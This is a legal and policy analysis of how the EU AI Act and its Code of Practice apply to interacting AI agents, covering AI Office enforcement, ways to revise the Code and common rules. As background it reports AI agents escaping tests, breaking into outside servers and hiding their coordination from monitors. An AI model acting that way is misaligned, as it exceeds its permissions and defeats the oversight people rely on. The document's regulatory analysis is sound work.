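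The same recital treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Apollo Research relies on this to argue that the Act covers models that companies deploy internally with tools and permissions. The argument is persuasive for a model that employees use every day to write code, but weaker for one still being tested. At least one of Apollo's readings also requires the company to use the system within the EU, so it might not cover work done in California.

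Part of the July case is simpler because GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance pointed out. OpenAI therefore had duties for that model, whatever the status of the internal one. But it would be odd if OpenAI had to report only what the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did, when those agents had planned and carried out the attack together with agents running on the internal model.

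The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether that exclusion applies when an agent escapes from a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the real world (MLex, 2026). This seems right in principle, since the exemption protects research and breaking into another company's servers wasn't part of OpenAI's experiment. But the escape was unplanned, so it doesn't fit easily under "testing" in real-world conditions.

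The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't give companies enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need an update if the exemption is broad enough to cover an escaped model.

### The enforcement record from August to December

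The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

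The Commission's language became sharper in September. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalling models in connection with specific incidents.

By mid-October, the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. In Anthropic's case, models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the first requests covered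 security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The European Commission asked more questions in November. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the companies had to describe every instance in which a model broke containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

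These are good questions to ask about agent ecosystems too. A company that has to list every breach of containment can't report only the ones that caused obvious damage. A regulator that collects such lists from several companies can look for patterns. The Commission has described its questions but not the answers.

In an analysis of the August requests, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, wrote on 2 December that supervision had been very cooperative before August and that the Office now expects companies to have prepared. The Commission has taken no new enforcement step so far in December, and by early in the month it had not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine.

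### What the AI Office can do next

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's powers over model providers as a sequence that starts with information requests. With the final sanctions that the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists, it looks like this:

1. **Information.** The Office requests documents such as Model Reports and safety tests. A company that doesn't answer, or gives incomplete or misleading information, can face a fine.
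2. **Evaluation.** The Office examines the model, for which it can demand access.
3. **Measures.** It can require the company to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** These can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

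According to Wilson Sonsini and Regnier, the Office can restrict models. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that it cannot and that its powers end with fines. He is partly right about how the power works, because the Office asks the company to act and relies on the threat of a fine if it refuses. He also doubts that a restriction would achieve much if the model remained available online.

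The Office can also act on a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts in June. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk at Union level. A simple majority must approve the alert, which names the provider and gives the facts and reasons. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert can lead to a designation, information requests, an evaluation and requests for measures. The panel can also have information requested from a provider if at least a third of its members (20 of 60) agree.

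This may be the fastest official route for an outside expert's concern about interacting agents to reach the regulator. But an alert concerns a particular model, so the panel would have to trace a danger arising among several companies' agents to one or more models. The panel's public role has so far been more modest. It met on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, then contributed questions to the requests for OpenAI and Anthropic.

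### Is enforcement too weak?

The most obvious criticism is that the unit responsible for these powers has too few staff. It had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. That is about one person for each company that received a request in August. By comparison, METR needed six days on site, more than a thousand transcripts and extensive AI assistance to study part of one incident.

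Another complaint is that the EU has relied too much on companies' goodwill. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency, ENISA, got access to these models through a voluntary arrangement that took five months and followed pressure from Parliament. Just as ENISA got access, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models, including Mythos 5, had reached the open internet during badly configured tests.

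An open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government, addresses both concerns. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote it, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. In Uuk's summary, they ask the EU to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, so the EU needs the capacity to check claims such as those about computing power and test results.

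The Commission says it is already enforcing the Act. Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" and said incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These could help it learn of incidents that a provider fails to notice or prefers not to report.

The criticism that the Office is slow is a little unfair. It sent its first requests three weeks after its powers took effect, and within three months it had rejected voluntary documents as insufficient and asked follow-up questions, which is fairly quick for a regulator. The criticism about verification is stronger. All the Office's known formal steps so far have been requests for information from companies, and it is hard to judge from a company's own description of its monitoring whether 1,200 agents could evade it.

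### A gap in the text or in its enforcement?

The Code already listed collusion, parallel copies and evasion of oversight, and OpenAI had to assess the risk of loss of control, so the July attack doesn't show that the Code overlooked cooperation between agents. A serious assessment under the existing wording could have led to a test that revealed the problem. But nobody outside the company could insist on one, and the AI Office didn't yet have its enforcement powers. For released models, the main problem therefore seems to be weak verification.

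The text has a gap for unreleased models. It does not make clear whether Article 2(8) exempts a model that escapes during a test, or when an incident without measurable harm becomes reportable. More staff could not resolve these questions. Guidance from the Commission would help, although the courts could disagree with it. The record contains much less evidence about agents from different companies, because the best-documented case involved one company's agents.

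Küsters suggests that the Commission could use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify the reporting of incidents during pre-release tests. One advantage of using the Code is that signatories could promise to report such incidents whether or not the Act requires it.

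## Can the Code be revised to cover agent ecosystems?

The AI Office can start revising the Code whenever it sees fit, though there is no public sign that it has begun. A revision could require providers to assess and test how their models behave among other agents, but it could bind only the model providers that sign it.

### The legal basis for a revision

Article 56(8) of the AI Act requires the AI Office to support reviews and updates of codes of practice where this is appropriate, especially when new standards appear. The paragraph doesn't set a deadline or procedure, or specify who writes the new text. Earlier paragraphs of the article presumably apply to revisions as well as to the first version. Under those paragraphs, the Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models and the national authorities to take part, while researchers, civil society and companies that build on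 the models "may support the process".

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may facilitate updates in response to new technology, changed risks or experience with the rules. If the two years run from publication, the first review is due by July 2027, though the Office could hold one earlier. A review may end without any change to the text.

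The drafters wanted more than this. In an appendix to the European Commission's third draft, they recommended three ways to keep the safety rules up to date:

- a comprehensive review every two years, after which providers could sign the new version
- guidance from the AI Office between reviews, to reflect current practice
- emergency updates to prevent or limit an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm

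They had not worked out how emergency updates would function, and asked for suggestions. The final chapter has no such appendix. Instead, in the statement accompanying the European Commission's final text, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code. They wrote that it should allow emergency updates that take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases. The Commission's FAQ mentions a possible "streamlined process" but not emergencies.

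Emergency updates are hard to reconcile with a voluntary code. The Commission intends to invite signatories to sign each new version, so an update would not apply to a company until the company signed it. Signatories could agree in advance to let the Office add temporary measures for, say, ninety days. That could help if somebody discovered a message that spreads from agent to agent and makes each one leak its owner's passwords.

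The European Commission's Q&A on the Code, last updated on 20 July 2026, still treats updates to the Code as a future matter. In September the Commission's main page on the Code offered only the July 2025 text. On 16 November the Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests. Uuk's list of topics from the briefing includes enforcement, cybersecurity and recent incidents, but not a new version of the Code. The Office may still be preparing one privately.

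### How long the first Code took

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, just before the AI Act entered into force. An initial consultation received 427 submissions by mid-September, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary at the end of the month.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Opening plenary | 30 September 2024 | |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 45 |
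| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 35 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 82 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | 121 |

The process took 283 days from the plenary to the final text, or just over nine months. The think tank interface puts it at eleven months, which is consistent with counting from the call for participants. The AI Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, so the drafters finished almost ten weeks late.

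The drafters could write quickly. The second draft came five weeks after the first, even though they had received 354 submissions in between. But getting from the third draft to the final text took four months, more than 40% of the total time. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that companies were attacking the EU's digital rules as too burdensome during this period.

The thirteen experts who wrote the text were unpaid, and most worked at institutions outside the EU. According to the Commission's Q&A, more than 1,400 participants sent in over 1,600 written submissions, and the drafters drew on 40 workshops. The member states had little influence, because the AI Board was still being set up when the work began and no national authority was operating yet. The drafters consulted the European Parliament in every round, although Article 56 gives it no role.

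Several disputes over the Code are visible in its drafts. The second draft attached key performance indicators to the measures, and the third dropped them. The second would also have required signatories to publish redacted versions of their Frameworks and Model Reports, while the third required this only where necessary to assess or reduce risk. External evaluation of models was also controversial.

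Even the list of compulsory risks was unsettled. The drafters renamed "loss of control" as "loss of human oversight" in the second draft, then changed it back in the third after participants said the original label was clearer. The AI Office suggested in a note in the second draft that its own guidelines might be a better place to address what counts as a systemic risk. It could raise the same point if someone proposed adding a risk related to agents.

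A revision limited to agents should take less time than the first Code, since it would start from a finished text. The chairs and vice-chairs also thought later reviews need not be as thorough as the first. But in 2025 everybody had a reason to finish by 2 August, when the duties for providers began to apply. Article 56(8) creates no such pressure, so a dispute over agents could easily drag on.

### What a code may contain

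Under Article 56(2), the Office and the Board must aim for codes that cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission reads the Code's purpose more narrowly than "at least" might suggest. Its Q&A describes the Code as helping providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones", or adding burdens.

Article 56(7) provides only for model providers to adhere to a code. A revised Code therefore could not require a hotel to check its booking agent or the operator of an agent protocol to keep logs. Signatories could promise to do more than the Act requires, but the Office could not fine them for breaking that promise unless doing so also breached the Act.

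A code can still influence other companies through the model provider. The chapter already mentions licences and usage restrictions as ways to limit access to a model, and tools that help others reduce its risks as a possible safeguard. Signatories could agree to require any company that runs their most capable models as agents to make each agent identify itself to the agents it deals with. A hotel using such an agent would then have this duty under its contract with the provider. This would work less well for models that anyone can download, since the provider can't cut off a customer who ignores the licence.

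Article 56(2)(d) gives such a measure some support, because it says codes should consider how systemic risks "may emerge and materialise along the AI value chain", which describes agent ecosystems quite well. But the definition of systemic risk also limits what the drafters can change. The chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so the drafters can't remove the condition that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

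### A fifth specified risk

A revised Code could add interacting agents to the four risks that every signatory must assess. The entry could cover large-scale harm from collusion, conflict or shared failure among AI agents, where the capabilities of the most advanced models make that harm materially more likely or more severe.

The legal basis would be the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources. Under Article 56(2)(c), a code should also help identify the type and nature of systemic risks.

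Adding a fifth specified risk would mainly stop providers from dismissing risks from interacting agents at the start. In the hypothetical bank run by savings assistants, a provider can now end its analysis by arguing that a simple program could cause the same harm. If the risk were specified, the provider would have to carry out the full analysis, normally with outside evaluators, before deciding that the risk was acceptable.

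The drafters would also have to adjust Measure 4.1, which requires capability tiers for every specified risk. These tiers would miss much of the danger from interacting agents, because a model that is harmless when it runs a thousand agents might be dangerous when it runs a million. The measure allows companies to add "other suitable metrics" to a tier, so a revised text could require them to include the number of agents or the share of a market that runs on one model.

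The best argument against this change is that the legal definition requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and putting a risk on the list doesn't make it so. A company that objected on this ground to a broad entry would probably be right.

The narrower wording avoids most of the problem. It would exclude price wars between simple bots but include agents that find security flaws together or hide their coordination from the people monitoring them. OpenAI's agents did something close to this in the attack on Hugging Face. Providers would still argue about whether a particular danger depends on advanced capabilities, but they would have to use test results to do so.

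### Compulsory tests with several agents

Another change would require providers to test their models together with other agents, based on the duty to evaluate models in Article 55(1)(a). Appendix 3.2 lists what tests must match, and the drafters could add the other agents that a model is likely to interact with.

The rule would need to limit the number of tests. If there are ten leading models, a provider could test its own in nine pairs and 36 groups of three, and could repeat each test with different instructions or numbers of copies. A reasonable minimum might be to run the model with copies of itself, with a rival provider's model of similar ability, and with one cheap model. In some runs, the agents would have conflicting goals or a reason to hide information from their owners.

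If the random samples in a Model Report recorded what the whole group of agents did, the AI Office could check them to see, for example, how two agents came to fix a price.

A revision should also close a loophole in the exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model. The exemption depends partly on what differences the company knows of between the two models, and a company that has never tested either one among other agents is unlikely to know whether they collude differently. The drafters could require companies to run at least a quick test comparing the two models among several agents before using the exemption.

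Providers could object that the science is too immature for a compulsory test. Article 55(1)(a) refers to "standardised protocols", and nobody has agreed on one for groups of agents from different companies. Results might depend on small choices in the setup, and a good score could create false confidence. This is a serious objection to a detailed test with a pass mark, but a weaker one to a duty to run some tests and report them, since the Code already requires state-of-the-art methods in other areas where methods are changing quickly. The chapter's recitals also encourage companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, which would lower the cost of testing.

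New tests would achieve less if the Code's list of risks stayed the same. Providers have to test only for risks they have identified, which would mostly be the four already on the list. Tests for those four would cover agents that cooperate to hack a company or avoid shutdown, but a provider could still leave out the risk of a bank run caused by interacting agents.

### Sharing incidents and near misses

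Neither of these changes would let one provider see what another's agents are doing. Suppose agents that reorder medicines run on models from three providers, and all of them consult the same database of drug names. The database fails for ten minutes, and the agents place several thousand wrong orders, which pharmacy staff catch in time. Each provider might notice a small cluster of strange orders among its own customers, but the three would have to compare records to learn that all the clusters began in the same minute.

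The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies must consider near misses involving similar models when they identify risks, but they may have no way to learn about their competitors' near misses. They report patterns in near misses to the AI Office as part of a serious-incident report, so these patterns may go unreported if no serious incident occurs.

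A revised Code could require signatories to report important near misses to the AI Office, which would remove names and trade secrets and circulate the patterns. Only the reporting would need a new commitment, because signatories must already take the Office's warnings into account when they identify risks.

Article 55(1)(c) covers reports to the AI Office and national authorities, but only about serious incidents, and it doesn't mention sharing with competitors. A duty to report near misses would therefore have a stronger basis in Article 55(1)(b), because near misses are evidence about the sources of systemic risk. Companies might object that such a duty extends their obligations, which the Commission has promised the Code won't do.

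The harder problem is that companies may look less carefully for near misses if the results could reach their rivals. Removing names would help only a little, because in a group of perhaps 5 to 15 providers, engineers could often guess whose agents had failed. Companies would also worry about giving the Office evidence against themselves. The chapter's recitals state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a revision could extend this to near misses. Starting with a narrow category would also help, such as failures involving agents from at least two providers, where each company has something to gain from the other's records.

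If the signatories would accept only one of the three changes, compulsory testing would probably be the best choice, because it has the clearest basis in the Act and would produce evidence for the other two.

### Changing the Code without rewriting it

The AI Office can also change what the Code means in practice by issuing guidance on how to interpret it. Signatories would not need to sign again, because they have already agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with the Office's guidance.

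Much of this work happens in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the taskforce is meant to help the Code be applied coherently. The Office's advice on analysing how people use a model came from the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that information about how people use a model can feed into several stages of the risk assessment. The Office could explain at a later meeting that companies should look for many agents acting in the same way at the same time.

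The same meeting dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses. Some companies want to be able to relax their own safety limits if a competitor releases an unsafe model first, reasoning that their model would then add little to the danger. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the Office stressed that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards. The chapter doesn't mention these clauses, so the Office was in effect setting a condition that isn't in the Code.

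That condition matters for agent ecosystems because ten providers could each be nearly right that their own agents add only a little to the risk of a bank run, and the bank could still fail. If the AI Office accepted this reasoning freely, no provider would be responsible for most of the risk.

The Commission also publishes reports on how to interpret individual commitments. Its report of 28 October 2026 on Commitment 8, which concerns responsibility for risk within a company, considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the rule's purpose. It also applies the principle of *effet utile*, which favours the reading that gives a rule practical effect. It then compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into a checklist and a list of priorities.

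A similar report on Appendix 3.2 could conclude that when most people use a model as an agent among other agents, testing it without other agents doesn't match its expected use. That conclusion would achieve part of what a compulsory multi-agent test would, and the Office could publish the report without needing any signatures.

The Office has also begun to use workshops to clarify the rules on testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside testers. The Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert advice for another workshop, on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. Either subject could include experience with groups of agents.

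Interpretation can clarify vague words such as "appropriate", but it can't turn an example into a duty or add a fifth item to a list of four. Guidance also doesn't bind the courts, so if the Office stretched the text too far, a company could challenge the reading when the Office tried to enforce it. Signatories might also feel that they had agreed to something else.

### Would companies sign a stricter text?

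Signatories can refuse a new version or withdraw from the Code at any time, so those that dislike a chapter on agents might leave. While the first Code was being drafted, several large providers said they would not sign the version proposed at the time, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The drafters later softened some of the requirements. Most of the largest Western developers signed the final text, but Meta did not.

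xAI's signature suggests another way out. The Commission let it sign the safety chapter alone, so it would presumably also let a company keep the transparency and copyright chapters and drop a stricter safety chapter. The Commission hasn't explained whether a company could go on relying on the 2025 text after declining its replacement.

But the Commission still expects companies outside the Code to explain how they meet their duties, for instance with a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the Code. After a revision, that comparison would presumably include the new tests for agents. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office knows less about how they comply.

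These incentives are probably strong enough to keep providers in the Code if the changes are modest. A provider that already runs tests with several agents would give up a lot by leaving over a duty to report them. Adding a broad fifth risk, or a duty to share sensitive data with competitors, could drive some companies away. The Office could make signing easier by introducing new measures gradually. In 2025 it promised to treat signatories that needed more time as acting in good faith, and it could do so again. If too many providers still refused to sign, the Commission might consider common rules, which would apply whether or not a provider had signed.

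### Does industry have too much influence?

Some critics have the opposite worry, that companies sign because they helped weaken the text. The Code is a form of co-regulation, in which the law sets the duties and public and private parties work out the details together. Italy, France and Germany pushed in this direction in November 2023, when they opposed untested rules for the largest models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Neither Parliament nor the Council had asked for codes of practice before the final closed-door negotiations on the Act.

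During the drafting, model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Most other participants could address the chairs live only at four plenaries, where few got to speak. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the resulting Code still lets providers partly define what compliance and safety mean. Companies decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them.

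There are good replies to part of this criticism. Article 56(3) itself gives providers a larger role than other participants, and only they can sign the Code. They also know their models best. The experts who wrote the text were independent and didn't need consensus, so they could adopt rules that most participants opposed, and sometimes did. Participants other than providers could also ask the chairs for separate meetings. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, companies and their associations usually write the codes of conduct themselves.

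The complaint about accountability is harder to answer. The experts wrote the Code, the companies decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the Board decided whether it was adequate, so no one was responsible for the whole. There was no formal vote. The chairs and vice-chairs may not reveal details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission, so it is difficult to find out why a particular requirement was removed. For a revision, the Office could publish a short note explaining each major change between drafts and naming who requested it. The third draft already summarised many of its changes but did not name the participants who requested them.

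Agents make it more important who helps draft the Code. Model providers can explain how their models behave, but the companies that connect agents to each other know more about where failures spread, and deployers know which failures their staff would catch. Article 56(3) lets the Office include both groups in the drafting, even though the Code can't bind them. The Office could easily improve the process by giving them their own workshops, as providers had in 2024 and 2025.

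## Can the Commission make the Code binding on every provider?

The Commission can't make the Code binding on companies that haven't signed it. Until 27 July 2026 it could have given the Code "general validity" throughout the EU, although it was never clear whether that would have bound non-signatories. The Commission can still adopt binding "common rules" for all providers of general-purpose models, but only if it first finds the Code inadequate, and in August 2025 it found the Code adequate.

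### What changed in Article 56(6)

Article 56(6) of the AI Act sets out how the EU checks codes of practice. Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice* (2024) reproduces the original wording, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the current wording.

| | Original wording | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
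| Who monitors whether a code meets its objectives | AI Office and AI Board | Commission and AI Board |
| Who assesses whether it covers Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office and AI Board | Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board" |
| Who publishes the adequacy assessment | AI Office and AI Board | Commission |
| General validity | The Commission may confer it by implementing act | No such power |

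The change came into force three days after its publication on 24 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

Parliament and the Council explained in recital 41 that the Commission should set uniform conditions by implementing act only where strictly necessary. They didn't consider this strictly necessary for codes of practice, because the codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity.

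The recital applies the same reasoning to codes on labelling AI-generated content. It also covers a compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The Commission must now replace that template with guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The change therefore looks more like a general tidying of the rules than an attempt to weaken this Code.

Readers can easily mistake the old rule for current law. Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the amended Act prints deleted and new text together, so anyone who copies a passage without its formatting may end up with both. The firm's earlier document, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), marks additions in green and deletions in red, but it shows the Commission's proposal, not the law that Parliament and the Council adopted. The Official Journal has the authentic text.

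### What general validity would have done

The Act never defined general validity. On the broadest reading, the Code would have become the only accepted way to show compliance, and Meta would have had to follow it despite refusing to sign.

There is a reasonable argument for this reading. Codes under Article 56 are already "at Union level", so general validity would have had no effect if it meant only that the Code applied in all 27 member states. Recital 117 of the original Act also presents general validity and common rules as alternatives, which suggests that both were meant to reach every provider.

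On the narrower reading, general validity would only have confirmed the Code's status. The phrase also appears in EU data protection law. There, once a supervisory authority has approved an industry's code of conduct, the Commission can extend the code's validity across the Union, but companies still choose whether to adhere to it.

The Commission's explanations varied on which step would let companies use the Code to demonstrate compliance. Its FAQ on the Code said it was approval by implementing act, but guidelines it published eight days after the Code said it was the adequacy assessment. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which concerns the separate labelling code, also treats the assessment as the step that lets companies rely on a code, and general validity as something the Commission could add.

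*EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the Code obtained general validity when the Commission and the Board endorsed it in August 2025. That can't be right under the Act's old wording, which required an implementing act for general validity.

The narrower reading seems better. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider that doesn't adhere to an "approved" code may use other adequate means to show that it complies. If approval ruled out those means, providers would lose this option exactly when the Act grants it. Recital 117 also allows for providers that "choose not to rely" on a code.

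If so, the EU lost less in July 2026 than it may seem. Even on the broad reading, general validity would have extended the 2025 text to more companies without adding to it. Meta would have had to assess the four specified risks, but it could have dismissed the risk of savings assistants causing a bank run as easily as any signatory can.

Making the Code binding on non-signatories would also have raised a legitimacy problem. In April 2025, Verfassungsblog (2025) criticised the drafting process for lacking structured rules, transparency and democratic safeguards. While the Code is voluntary, companies that object to this process can refuse to sign, but they would lose that option if the Commission then imposed the Code on them.

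### Who wanted the power removed?

The Commission itself proposed giving up the power to make the Code binding. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) covers the removal in one sentence. The Commission described its amendments as technical and did no impact assessment because, it said, there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. It still supported the Code, which the same memorandum lists among the initiatives that make the rules clearer.

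There is little sign of dispute over the change. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects responses from 21 member states. Seven of them opened with general comments, mostly about deadlines and a proposed ban on AI-generated sexual images made without consent. None of these general comments mentioned codes of practice.

In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine civil society organisations urged Parliament to reject the whole Omnibus as a rollback of safeguards. Their summary of its main outcomes covers the delay to the high-risk rules, weaker public registration and the special treatment of machinery, but not general validity. This suggests that few people thought the power worth defending, though a government may still have objected in its detailed comments or in the closed negotiations.

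### The power that remains

The Commission still has its power under Article 56(9), because the Omnibus replaced only paragraph 6 of that article. It may adopt common rules for implementing Articles 53 and 55 if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The drafters finished the code in July 2025, so the Commission can now use this power only if the AI Office finds the code inadequate.

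(Paragraph 9 still refers to a finding by the AI Office, although paragraph 6 now gives the assessment to the Commission. This shouldn't matter, because the Act treats references to the Office as references to the Commission.)

The Commission's power under Article 56(9) probably hasn't expired, though no court has ruled on the question. A provider might argue otherwise from Recital 117, which refers to a code that is unfinished or not deemed adequate "by the time this Regulation becomes applicable", as if a deadline covered both situations. But Article 56(9) applies the date only to an unfinished code, and a recital can't override an article. The Commission must also monitor codes regularly, which would achieve little if it could do nothing about one that had stopped working.

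To use it, the Commission would have to go through four steps:

1. **The finding.** The Commission assesses whether the Code covers Articles 53 and 55 and publishes a negative result. It must give the Board's opinion great weight, but the Board has no veto.
2. **The draft.** The Commission writes the common rules. It normally publishes important draft implementing acts for four weeks of public comment.
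3. **The committee.** Representatives of the member states vote on the draft under the examination procedure, which Regulation (EU) No 182/2011 lays down.
4. **Adoption.** If the vote allows it, the Commission adopts the rules, and they bind every provider within their scope.

Parliament and the Council can object that a draft goes beyond the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the draft, but it may keep the text as it is.

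The committee decides by qualified majority, which means at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The vote can end in three ways:

| Committee vote | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | It must adopt the rules |
| Qualified majority against | It can't adopt them, but may amend the draft or go to an appeal committee |
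| Neither | It may usually adopt them, with some exceptions |

One exception applies when a simple majority of member states opposes the draft. Another covers acts that concern the protection of human health or safety. Common rules on systemic risk would arguably fall under the second exception, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions both public health and safety. If the committee had no qualified majority for or against the draft, the Commission would have to amend it or take it to the appeal committee, where the member states vote again. The Commission could adopt the rules if the appeal committee was also undecided.

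A few large countries could therefore cause considerable delay. Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population, so they and any fourth country could prevent a qualified majority in favour. All three governments preferred codes to binding rules in 2023. Their views may have changed since the incidents of 2026, but the Commission would need to find out before it declared the Code inadequate.

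### Could new technology make the Code inadequate?

The Commission published its favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for model providers began to apply. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports the conclusion that the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The AI Board's separate assessment was also favourable. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice*, the Commission noted that the Code remained subject to monitoring, evaluation and possible adaptation.

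The best argument for reversing the finding is that new technology can change what the legal duties require, even if their wording stays the same. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation and the mitigation of systemic risks from a model's use. If by 2028 most people use the leading models through agents that negotiate, buy and share information with other agents, a code that still lets providers test each model in isolation might no longer cover either duty, even though it did in 2025.

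On the other hand, the test under Article 56(6) is whether the Code covers the legal obligations, which it could do without naming every danger. The Code already requires providers to look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones and to match their tests to a model's expected use. The Commission could reasonably conclude that these general requirements extend to agent ecosystems and that providers are applying them badly, in which case the remedy would be enforcement or guidance.

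The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits this second explanation better, because the Code already listed the main warning signs. The Commission could support a finding of inadequacy by pointing to a problem the Code doesn't cover. For example, agents built on three companies' models might cause a serious payments failure even though each company had fully followed the Code, which did not require any of them to look for the problem.

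The AI Office is at least collecting relevant information. Uuk reports that the Office's November briefing to the Advisory Forum included a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. But the Commission is still putting work into the Code, and its October report on Commitment 8 suggests that it does not plan to abandon the text.

Reversing the finding would also hurt the companies that had cooperated. Signatories can rely on the Code only because the Commission assessed it as adequate. If the Commission withdrew that assessment, they would have to show compliance by other means until the common rules were in place, possibly for months. They could also fairly object to being fined for following a code that the Commission had told them was adequate.

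The Commission could limit the damage by preparing the new rules before announcing that the Code is inadequate. It might also declare only the safety chapter inadequate. Article 56(9) refers to a whole code, but the Commission already lets companies sign chapters separately, so it could probably treat them separately here too. It would still have to explain why it hadn't taken the less disruptive step of revising the Code.

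### What common rules could say about agents

Common rules could bind more companies than the Code, but they couldn't go beyond the Act. This limit comes from Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a law give the Commission implementing powers where uniform conditions are necessary. In a 2014 judgment about the EU's job-matching network, EURES, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may use such powers to add detail to a law, but not to amend or supplement it, even in its non-essential parts.

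It is often hard to say where detail ends and supplementing begins. Applied to the main proposals on agent ecosystems, the limit would probably work like this:

| Possible common rule | Could the Commission adopt it? |
|---|---|
| Test models with systemic risk alongside other agents | Probably, as detail on the duty to evaluate models |
| Always assess collusion or shared failure that depends on the most advanced capabilities | Probably, since common rules may deal with the types and sources of systemic risk |
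| Assess all large-scale harm from interacting agents, however simple the agents | No, because this would widen the Act's definition of systemic risk |
| Report near misses as well as serious incidents | Doubtful, because the Act's reporting duty mentions only serious incidents |
| Require pharmacies or protocol operators to keep logs of agents' interactions | No, because Articles 53 and 55 bind only model providers |

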